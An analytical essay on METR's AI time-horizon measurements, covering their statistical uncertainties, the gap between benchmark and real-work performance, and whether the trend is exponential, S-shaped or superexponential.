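Sampling error is greatest at the top of the chart. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's early set. One or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably, and a developer could get them by training on similar problems in cybersecurity and machine learning.

The revised set has the same weakness at greater lengths. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, a range that covers more than a year of progress at the recent pace. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks caused nearly all the drop. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained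 on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often worth a factor of two in either direction. It also measured how other choices would change recent models' horizons:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve for success against task length | Up to 35% shorter | Up to twice as long |
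| Leave out the public tasks | Usually within 5–10%; 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | Shorter for many recent models |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths | About 30% shorter for the leading models, possibly 0–60% | About 20% longer, possibly 0–50% |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10–15% shorter | Little change |

Because METR fits a logistic curve to the results, a model's estimated time horizon can fall when the model does better on easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length than it would without them.

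Errors in the task lengths also don't cancel out. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single human timings within a factor of three. The tasks recorded as longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

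These errors affect the long-run trend much less than the recent one. The horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), so an error of a factor of two at one end changes that count by 7%. It doubled only 2.6 times between o3 (two hours) and Opus 4.6, so the same error changes the count by nearly 40%. In its note on the limitations of time horizons, METR stands by the long-run slope but reports that Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers, worries that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025.

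### Reliability of models and of people

METR's formula gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that β, which sets how sharply success falls with task length, is about 0.8. On the same curve, the model's 99% horizon is roughly half a minute.

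METR warns that its data cannot support estimates of time horizons at a 99% success rate. Such estimates would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Yet METR thinks some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

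If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and their trends are parallel on a logarithmic axis. A stricter standard then delays every milestone without changing the shape of the curve. METR found that a shared β predicted unseen results better than a separate one for each model, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon, which implies a delay of about two and a half doublings, or nine months at the recent pace. If β varied between models, the two trends could diverge, but the data are too limited to measure this well.

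A fixed success rate is also an odd standard for comparing AI with people, who fail more often at longer tasks too. Lewis notes that METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. A forecaster could instead measure the task length up to which a model is at least as reliable as a person.

This can change the curve considerably. Suppose people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a β of 0.4, while models have a β of 0.8, so people's success falls half as sharply as tasks get longer. Setting the two formulas equal gives a crossing point at h²/1.5 hours, where h is the model's horizon in hours. A model with a 3-hour horizon is at least as reliable as people on tasks of up to 6 hours, and one with a 6-hour horizon on tasks of up to 24 hours. Each doubling of the ordinary horizon quadruples the crossing point, so a straight trend on a logarithmic axis stays straight but becomes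 twice as steep.

If people and models had the same β, a model would overtake people on tasks of every length as soon as its horizon passed 1.5 hours, and the new curve would be vertical. The human data are too poor to tell how close that assumption is to the truth. METR left failed attempts out of its timings because testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

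Forecasters are usually interested in METR's tasks as a proxy for other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while much office work depends on background knowledge, vague instructions and cooperation with colleagues.

Even among well-defined tasks, horizons differ greatly between fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. In some fields, human time may not measure difficulty at all. On SWE-Lancer, a set of priced programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours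 of work.

For one of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the tests. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

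OpenAI's internal data show that its agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an "automated research intern" whose tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company limited that description to well-defined tasks under human direction, so the system could still perform much worse on ordinary assignments.

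Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Naam estimates the gap between benchmarks and real work by converting models' ECI scores into METR-style 80% horizons and comparing them with horizons based on internal use at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the internal-use horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. He also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal-use horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal-use horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer measure of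 the gap because they compare each model with itself.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. At about five ECI points per doubling, a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 25 points, which is more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An error in the conversion could explain part of the gap, but only a very large error could explain all of it.

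Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. If Anthropic is ahead, his numbers would understate what the best models can do at work, but that would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse at work than their benchmark scores suggest.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. Suppose that β is 1 and that 15% of real tasks are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. To complete 80% of all tasks, the model must complete 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from a quarter of h to a sixteenth, while its 50% horizon falls by only 30%. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. A person would fail these tasks too, so a fair comparison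 needs human success rates on the same tasks.

The 46% success rate that Udinmwen reports also suggests that the gap between benchmarks and real work is smaller at 50% success than at 80%. If that rate describes the same kind of work as Naam's data, OpenAI's 50% horizon is somewhere near two hours, about ten times its 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, so the gap would be about half as large at 50%, though still a factor of more than 15.

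### A lower level or slower growth

Time horizons on real work can be much shorter than on benchmarks and still grow at the same rate. If real-work horizons are 33 times shorter but both double every 3.6 months, real work lags by about five doublings, or 18 months, and the two lines are parallel on a logarithmic axis. The differences between fields and the results of Epoch AI's test relate to this lag and provide little evidence about the growth rate.

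Slower growth in real horizons would be a much bigger problem for forecasters. If benchmark horizons grew tenfold a year while real horizons doubled, a 33-fold gap would become 165-fold after one year and 825-fold after two. Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing the slow growth of OpenAI's real 80% horizon from June to October 2026.

Changes in the work could produce the same pattern. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers give models harder but not longer tasks as the models improve, the measured horizon rises more slowly than the models' ability.

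There is also reason to expect benchmark horizons to grow faster than real ones, because developers train models on tasks that can be graded automatically. For the same reason, METR finds it hard to build gradable tests that do not overstate real-world performance. The gap could keep widening if companies devote more and more training to such tasks. A company could distinguish this effect from a change in the work by keeping a fixed sample of real assignments, including some that only people can grade, and giving it to each new model.

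## Can the data show when growth will level off?

The time horizons METR measures for AI models have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. The early part of an S-curve also grows exponentially, so this record is compatible with a horizon that keeps doubling and with one that soon levels off. To tell the two apart before growth levels off, a forecaster would have to detect the slowdown while it is still small.

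### How far an S-curve lags behind an exponential

Suppose the time horizon h follows a logistic curve with ceiling L, early growth rate r and an inflection point at date m:

h = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Long before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve almost coincides with a pure exponential:

E = L · e^(r(t − m))

Dividing h by E gives 1/(1 + e^(r(t − m))), which equals 1 − h/L. In logarithms, the S-curve's shortfall from the exponential is

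ln E − ln h = −ln(1 − h/L)

The percentage shortfall equals the share of the ceiling that the curve has reached. For example, at a tenth of its ceiling, the S-curve is 10% below the exponential. Dividing the logarithm by 0.693 converts it into doublings. The table assumes that the horizon at first doubles every 3.6 months, the pace of METR's recent results.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall in doublings | Current doubling time | Time from inflection point |
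|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 3.6 months | 24 months before |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4 months | 11 months before |
| 25% | 0.4 | 4.8 months | 6 months before |
| 50% | 1 | 7.2 months | 0 |
| 75% | 2 | 14 months | 6 months after |
| 90% | 3.3 | 36 months | 11 months after |

At first, an S-curve falls short of an exponential by much less than the uncertainty in the measurements. According to METR (2026), a model's confidence interval often extends by a factor of two in both directions. An S-curve doesn't fall that far below the exponential until it reaches its inflection point.

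A single measurement is weak evidence of where the ceiling is. The formulas also give 1/h = 1/E + 1/L, so if the exponential trend predicts a horizon of exactly 12 hours for a new model, a ceiling of 1,200 hours would reduce that to 11.9 hours, a ceiling of 120 hours to 10.9, and a ceiling of 24 hours to 8. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is far too wide to distinguish between these ceilings.

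A trend fitted to many models is more precise than the estimate for any single model. METR (2026) notes that models' results are correlated, which makes comparisons between models a little more precise than their separate intervals suggest. But the forecaster must estimate the growth rate from the same data, so a small shortfall can make the fitted exponential slightly less steep instead of appearing as a departure from it.

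Better tests reduce the uncertainty for a while. METR (2026) reported that adding longer tasks in January 2026 lowered the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of the new task set. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans widens the intervals by another 14%.

The gap widens quickly after the inflection point, reaching two doublings within six months in the table. Good measurements should therefore show a plateau within a year or so of its start, but they cannot detect one that lies beyond the longest tasks in the test.

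METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its chart partly because, with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. It also sees no evidence that growth has begun to slow.

### Forecasts made before the inflection point

The difficulty is not peculiar to AI. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examined S-curve forecasts in general and found them unreliable unless the data extend past the inflection point. They separate growth into two parts:

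growth per unit of time = r · H(h) · h

H is the damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, L. In a logistic curve, H = 1 − h/L. Early data contain a lot of information about r but very little about H, because H is still close to 1. After the inflection point, the reverse is true.

Even data without noise might not reveal the ceiling, because damping need not follow the logistic formula. Suppose H stays at exactly 1 until the horizon reaches half its ceiling, and then starts to fall. Curves with ceilings of 20, 200 and 2,000 hours would be identical up to 10 hours, so we could not tell them apart with any number of perfect measurements below that point.

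Sandberg and colleagues compare two simulated epidemics. In one, a tenth of the population has 30% immunity and the rest has 80%. In the other, a tenth has 10% immunity and the rest has none, but infected people in the larger group take ten days to become infectious instead of one. The two case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. They see the same problem with new technologies, whose first users are all innovators and early adopters. If later users behave differently, the early data contain no information about the inflection point or the ceiling.

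Fitted S-curves also tend to predict that growth will level off too early and at too low a level. When the data end before the real inflection point, the fit tends to place that point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound in most cases. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasts put the peak just ahead while production kept rising. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the real number was at least ten times higher.

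They also ran a simulation, taking five noisy measurements from the early part of a logistic curve whose ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. These averages don't show that early data can reveal the ceiling, because the method assumed in advance that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so an estimate made without any data would also have averaged 1.

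*Trying to fit a logistic curve* reports a harsher test without that assumption. Standard fitting software could not find a best curve from 16 noisy points in the first 12% of the curve's rise, and it failed again with points up to the inflection point. With points up to 88% of the true ceiling, its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 times the true value. The range narrowed to 0.90–1.18 only when the data reached 95%.

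The noise in that test was equally large at every point, so it obscured the smallest values. METR's errors are closer to a fixed percentage of each horizon, which makes its early points relatively more accurate. But early points mainly improve the estimate of the growth rate. A commenter on the post simulated 10,000 of them and could estimate the growth rate to within about 10%, but the ceiling remained very uncertain.

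Outside knowledge can help show where growth will level off when the early data cannot. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains, so forecasters have an upper bound on L, the level where the curve flattens, before they fit it. They know of no comparable maximum for the length of task that an AI model can complete.

### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The best-fitting logistic curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. They considered continued exponential growth plausible too, and presented the curve to show that the data supported a plateau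 about as well, not as a firm forecast.

According to Ge and colleagues, METR also fitted an S-curve in its original paper but reached the opposite conclusion, placing the inflection point far in the future. METR fitted its trend line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself.

Suppose a curve misses every model's horizon by 10%. For GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes, the miss is 0.4 minutes and adds 0.16 to the sum of squared errors. For GPT-5, at 137 minutes, the miss is 13.7 minutes and adds 188, more than a thousand times as much. If the curve put GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of two, that tenfold error would add less than 0.1. With errors measured in logarithms, a 10% miss would count the same for every model, and the tenfold error would count far more.

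The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the latest models. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, the horizons of these models, measured in minutes, rose in a nearly straight line. The middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, so the best fit placed its inflection point among these models. Sandberg and colleagues describe this bias towards the present.

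The leading model of June 2025, o3, had a horizon of less than two hours on METR's original tasks. If that was half the ceiling, the fitted curve levels off below four hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, a model the paper did not include, though the lower end of the estimate's uncertainty range was under two hours. On 20 February, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the implied ceiling.

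METR's change of tasks in January explains some of that gap, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to at most about six hours. That is half the estimate for Opus 4.6, but near the lower end of that estimate's wide interval. Later data provide clearer evidence. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 110 days, when a curve that had passed its inflection point 17 months earlier should have been almost flat.

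The single S-curve failed, but its proponents have become more confident. A later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, appeared as *Position*, with a subtitle denying that AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, which the original had posed as a question. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past.

### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which the time horizon is a product of two abilities:

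h = a · B(t) · (1 + c · R(t))

B(t) is the quality of the base model, which comes from pretraining and other training that does not teach long reasoning. R(t) is the quality of its reasoning, and a and c are constants. Both B and R follow S-curves that rise from 0 to 1. For models without reasoning, the bracketed term equals 1. If c were 9, reasoning at its best would multiply the horizon by ten.

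The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. On this account, growth from base models was slowing when reasoning models arrived and kept the total rising.

Ge and colleagues compared this model with others by calculating the mean squared error in the horizons. They also tried the same product with exponentials or flexible splines in place of the S-curves. The last column shows the square root of each mean squared error, which is a typical miss in minutes.

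| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product of S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product of exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors are poor evidence for a plateau because the curves were fitted in different ways. Ge and colleagues chose the single S-curve to minimise this error measure, METR's line minimises a different one, and the three products maximise the probability of the models' recorded successes and failures on individual tasks. The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. A product of exponentials becomes a plain exponential when c is close to zero, so it could match METR's line if both were fitted in the same way, but its error is more than eight times as large.

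Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, because they saw no alternative with only 15 models. This favours curves with more adjustable constants.

The forecast from the product is harder to judge than the one from the single S-curve, because it didn't predict flattening until mid-2026. Growth should have slowed to roughly half its earlier rate when reasoning reached its inflection point, with base ability already near its ceiling. METR's November results show no sign of this, but a doubling time fitted to a longer run of models could hide a slowdown that began in June.

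Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about multiplying any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Suppose each of three components, on its own, would double the horizon once a year. Together they double it every four months. When one component levels off, the doubling time rises to six months. It rises to twelve months when the second levels off, and growth stops when the third does. The product of the curves can look exponential for a long time, but its growth slows at each inflection point.

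METR's trend instead sped up in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this because it adds reasoning as a new multiplier that earlier AI models lacked, whereas in the theorem all the components grow from the start. Growth can keep a constant pace only if a new component begins to contribute whenever an old one levels off. Air-speed records rose in this way as jets replaced propellers.

This part of the argument holds even though the June 2025 date was wrong. If each advance in AI has its own ceiling, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that further advances as large as reasoning will arrive in time. That may well be right, since breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. But no one can tell from the fit whether another is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the technology.

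### Four trajectories through the same points

The fault in the single S-curve fit does not establish that the exponential is right. A more careful reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, began with each model's successes and failures on individual tasks. It used an item response model like the one behind the ECI, with a separate difficulty for every task. It then assumed that ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, had followed one of four paths over time:

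- a straight line, which means exponential growth in hours;
- a quadratic curve, which means superexponential growth;
- a power law, which can bend either way;
- a saturating curve, which levels off at a ceiling.

All four paths fitted the data almost equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. The table shows the average date, with a 95% interval, when each path reaches two very long horizons at 50% success. Some forecasters use the longer horizon, 125 years of human work, as a threshold for fully automated coding.

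| Path of ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

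Each interval includes only the uncertainty within one type of curve. A forecaster who trusted the straight line would report a 14-month range for when AI reaches the one-month horizon, even though another curve that fits the same data almost never reaches it. Each interval is also too narrow even if its curve is the right one, because the reanalysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

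The data were somewhat informative. The straight-line model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The power law could have shown growth slowing, but the fitted curve bent upwards. That is evidence against a gradual slowdown within the period, but a power law has no ceiling, so it could not represent growth that stops later. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date barely differed from the one implied by the analyst's starting assumptions.

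One respondent pointed out that METR has data back to GPT-2 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves' scores differed by at most about three points, which made it no easier to choose among them. The longer record contains a bend that none of the four smooth curves fits well.

Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted later models and found differences between the curves. But none of the eight had a ceiling, so the test doesn't show whether the faster progress will level off.

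### How long should an unexplained trend last?

If the data cannot determine the shape of the curve, a forecaster still needs a default. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed one in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to forecasters who assume that this will happen just as they are making their forecast. He ranks the S-curve by Ge and colleagues first in a mock hall of fame of such mistakes, ahead of forecasts that solar power was about to level off.

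Alexander prefers to predict the end of a trend from its causes. When nobody understands them, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process will last, on average, about as long again as it has lasted already. He gives the example of walking past a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the sign reads 100,000 years, but quite likely if it reads ten minutes.

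The calculation assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the trend. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old. It would end within two more years only if at least 7/9 of its life had already passed. A random moment falls within the remaining 2/9 with a probability of

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years, until 2033. In general, a trend that is t years old has an s/(t + s) chance of ending within s years.

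The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as another possible start. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024 on the ECI and in October 2024 on the time horizon, which suggests two later starting dates.

| Start of trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of ending by |
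|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| April 2024 | 2.1 years | 49% | Mid-2028 |
| October 2024 | 1.6 years | 56% | End of 2027 |

The earlier start dates fit the claim that AI will keep improving quickly, though not necessarily at the present rate. The later ones fit the claim that it will keep improving at the present rate, which forecasters assume when they extend the steep part of a chart. Alexander himself says the count should start when the trend last changed shape. If that was in 2024, his rule implies about an even chance that the current pace will end within two years, more than twice his 22%.

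The current pace could also end because progress accelerates, and the change in 2024 was a speed-up. The rule gives the chance that a trend will change but not the direction of the change. The 49% and 56% figures therefore include the chance of further acceleration, so neither is the probability that progress will stall.

A single trend's history is not enough to tell whether the rule works. If a trend lasts ten years, a forecaster who applies the rule after two years expects it to end after four, which is too early, and one who applies it after eight years expects it to end after sixteen, which is too late. For any trend, the median forecast is too early when made in the first half of the trend's life and too late when made in the second. A fair test would need many trends, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

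The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. Many people began studying AI charts because the curve had recently become steep. The rule underestimates how long a boom will last if people tend to start looking early in it, and overestimates this if they tend to start near the peak. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a similar rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. They accept that it can help estimate the date of an inflection point if the starting date is known, but urge caution even then.

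Alexander's rule is most useful against forecasters who predict an imminent plateau only because all exponentials end. Any decent account of the causes of growth should take precedence over it. *METR Time Horizons* gave one early in 2026, when the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand very quickly while it used little of their computing budgets. If reinforcement learning's share of the budget grows from 1% to 50%, the compute it uses rises fiftyfold even when the total stays the same, but after that the share can at most double. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time still amounts to a tenfold increase each year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

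## Why do some forecasters expect faster-than-exponential growth?

Some forecasters expect the doubling time of AI time horizons to keep shrinking. The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over all the programming at the leading AI company early in 2027. Superintelligence, or AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, follows within about a year. A supplement estimated when programming would be fully automated, partly by extending METR's trend. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he originally gave superexponential growth of the horizon a 45% chance, the same as exponential growth, and now gives it about 90%.

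### A series of shrinking doublings

The superexponential version of the forecast assumes that each doubling takes a fixed fraction, r, of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes time T, the second takes rT and the third r²T. The total time for n doublings is

S = T + rT + r²T + … + r^(n−1)T

Multiplying both sides by r and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and the last:

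S = T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, the doubling times shrink geometrically, so infinitely many doublings fit into a time of T/(1 − r). With METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months and r = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. In the table, the starting horizon is 16 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if every doubling takes 3.6 | Months if r = 0.9 |
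|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 working months | 18 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 8 working years | 36 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 8,400 working years | 72 | 31.6 |
| 40 | 9 billion working years | 144 | 35.5 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 36 |

For the first year or so, the two curves are close together. Almost all of the difference comes in the third year.

The idea is older than time horizons. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers that they themselves improve. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next one, so r is 0.5. If the first doubling takes two years, the speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

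Small changes in r have a large effect on when the horizon becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, this happens after 2 years when r is 0.85, 3.75 years when it is 0.92, 6 years when it is 0.95 and 30 years when it is 0.99. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the group's later model, which keeps this mechanism but applies it to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Each doubling of the horizon needs fewer factors of ten of growth in effective compute than the previous doubling, by a fixed ratio. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the dates are the same as before. If its growth rate halved after 24 months in the example above, the remaining 12 months of progress would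 take 24 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 48 months instead of 36.

With the December 2025 model's default settings, r is 0.92 and superintelligence arrives in July 2034. Changing only r, to 1, moves the arrival date to after 2045. Under faster assumptions designed to reproduce the 2027 scenario, changing r from 0.85 to 1 moves the arrival date from December 2027 to November 2034.

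How much the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth affects forecasts of nearer milestones depends on the current doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, found that assuming purely exponential growth delayed the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that the recent doubling time of about four months would continue, the date was 2030. A forecaster can therefore expect rapid automation without expecting faster-than-exponential growth.

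If growth is superexponential, a forecast depends less on the time horizon needed to fully automate coding, which is also uncertain. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo thought full automation would require an 80% time horizon of one year, while Lifland's estimate was 125 years. The gap is seven doublings, or 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model, raising the threshold from one year to 125 years delayed full automation by only 14 months. However, the forecast then depends much more on r, which is at least as hard to estimate.

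### A system with no finite horizon

The main argument for superexponential growth rests on the definition of an 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 80%. If a future system were better than the best people at coding tasks of every length, and its success rate never fell to 80%, it would have no finite 80% horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

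This depends on measuring a problem's difficulty by how long a person takes to solve it. Problems that no person can solve have no human completion time, so they do not count, even though some may always be too hard for any machine. Lifland also requires the AI to work at least as efficiently as a person, so it cannot reach a long horizon simply by using enormous amounts of computing power.

One objection is that very long tasks offer more chances to fail. Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. Its success rate falls to 50% at about 690 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that to about 1,390 steps, so an error rate that halves at regular intervals produces exponential growth in the horizon. The horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate reaches zero.

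The original *AI 2027* forecast included a similar reservation, noting that an AI's time horizon stays finite as long as its success rate keeps falling with task length, and that people's success rates fall too.

In a later defence of the argument, Lifland imagined human programmers working 100 times faster than normal. If a single attempt at a task succeeds only 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts produce at least one success 87% of the time. The programmers would have an infinite 80% horizon if the success rate of a single attempt never fell below 1.6%, however long the task. This shows that mistakes need not limit the horizon, but it assumes that the programmers can recognise a correct result, which is easy when a program must pass a test but much harder when a project's value takes years to become clear.

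Even an infinite time horizon might mean less than it seems to. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when a machine's reliability reaches 100%, though a chart of the reliability itself shows no dramatic change at that point. A system with an infinite METR horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in METR's test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

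A more serious weakness is that the argument gives no date for the speed-up. By this reasoning, the trend must speed up for a system with no finite horizon to arrive, but that holds whether the system arrives in 2030 or 2130. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a 16-hour horizon reaches 1,000 working years in just over five years. The trend could therefore stay exponential through every task length an employer would care about and speed up only after that.

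Lifland thinks such a late and sudden turn is unlikely. He expects a transition that begins with newer models' success rates falling less steeply as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, this would appear as a fall in β, which sets the steepness of the decline. He told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet. METR's finding that a single β for all models predicts results better than separate values supports his view. The argument's most specific early sign has therefore not been seen so far, although the data may be too limited to show a small change.

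Doubling times can also keep shrinking without the horizon ever becoming infinite, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses. If successive doublings take 3.6 months, 3.6/1.1, 3.6/1.2 and so on, the first five take 15.2 months, only two weeks longer than with r = 0.9. The first 40 take 59 months, compared with 35.5 when r = 0.9. The total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so the horizon stays finite at every date. Even a confirmed acceleration would therefore not establish when, or whether, the curve becomes vertical.

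### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

A second argument gives a reason to expect the acceleration to start earlier. Lifland compares the step from one-minute to five-minute tasks with the step from 100-year to 500-year tasks. For the first step, a model must learn many separate pieces of specialised knowledge. A model that can manage a 100-year project can already plan, divide up work, notice mistakes and change course, so it needs few extra skills for a 500-year project. Any improvement in these general skills also helps at many stages of many tasks.

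The original forecast suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so r = 0.9 matches the guess.

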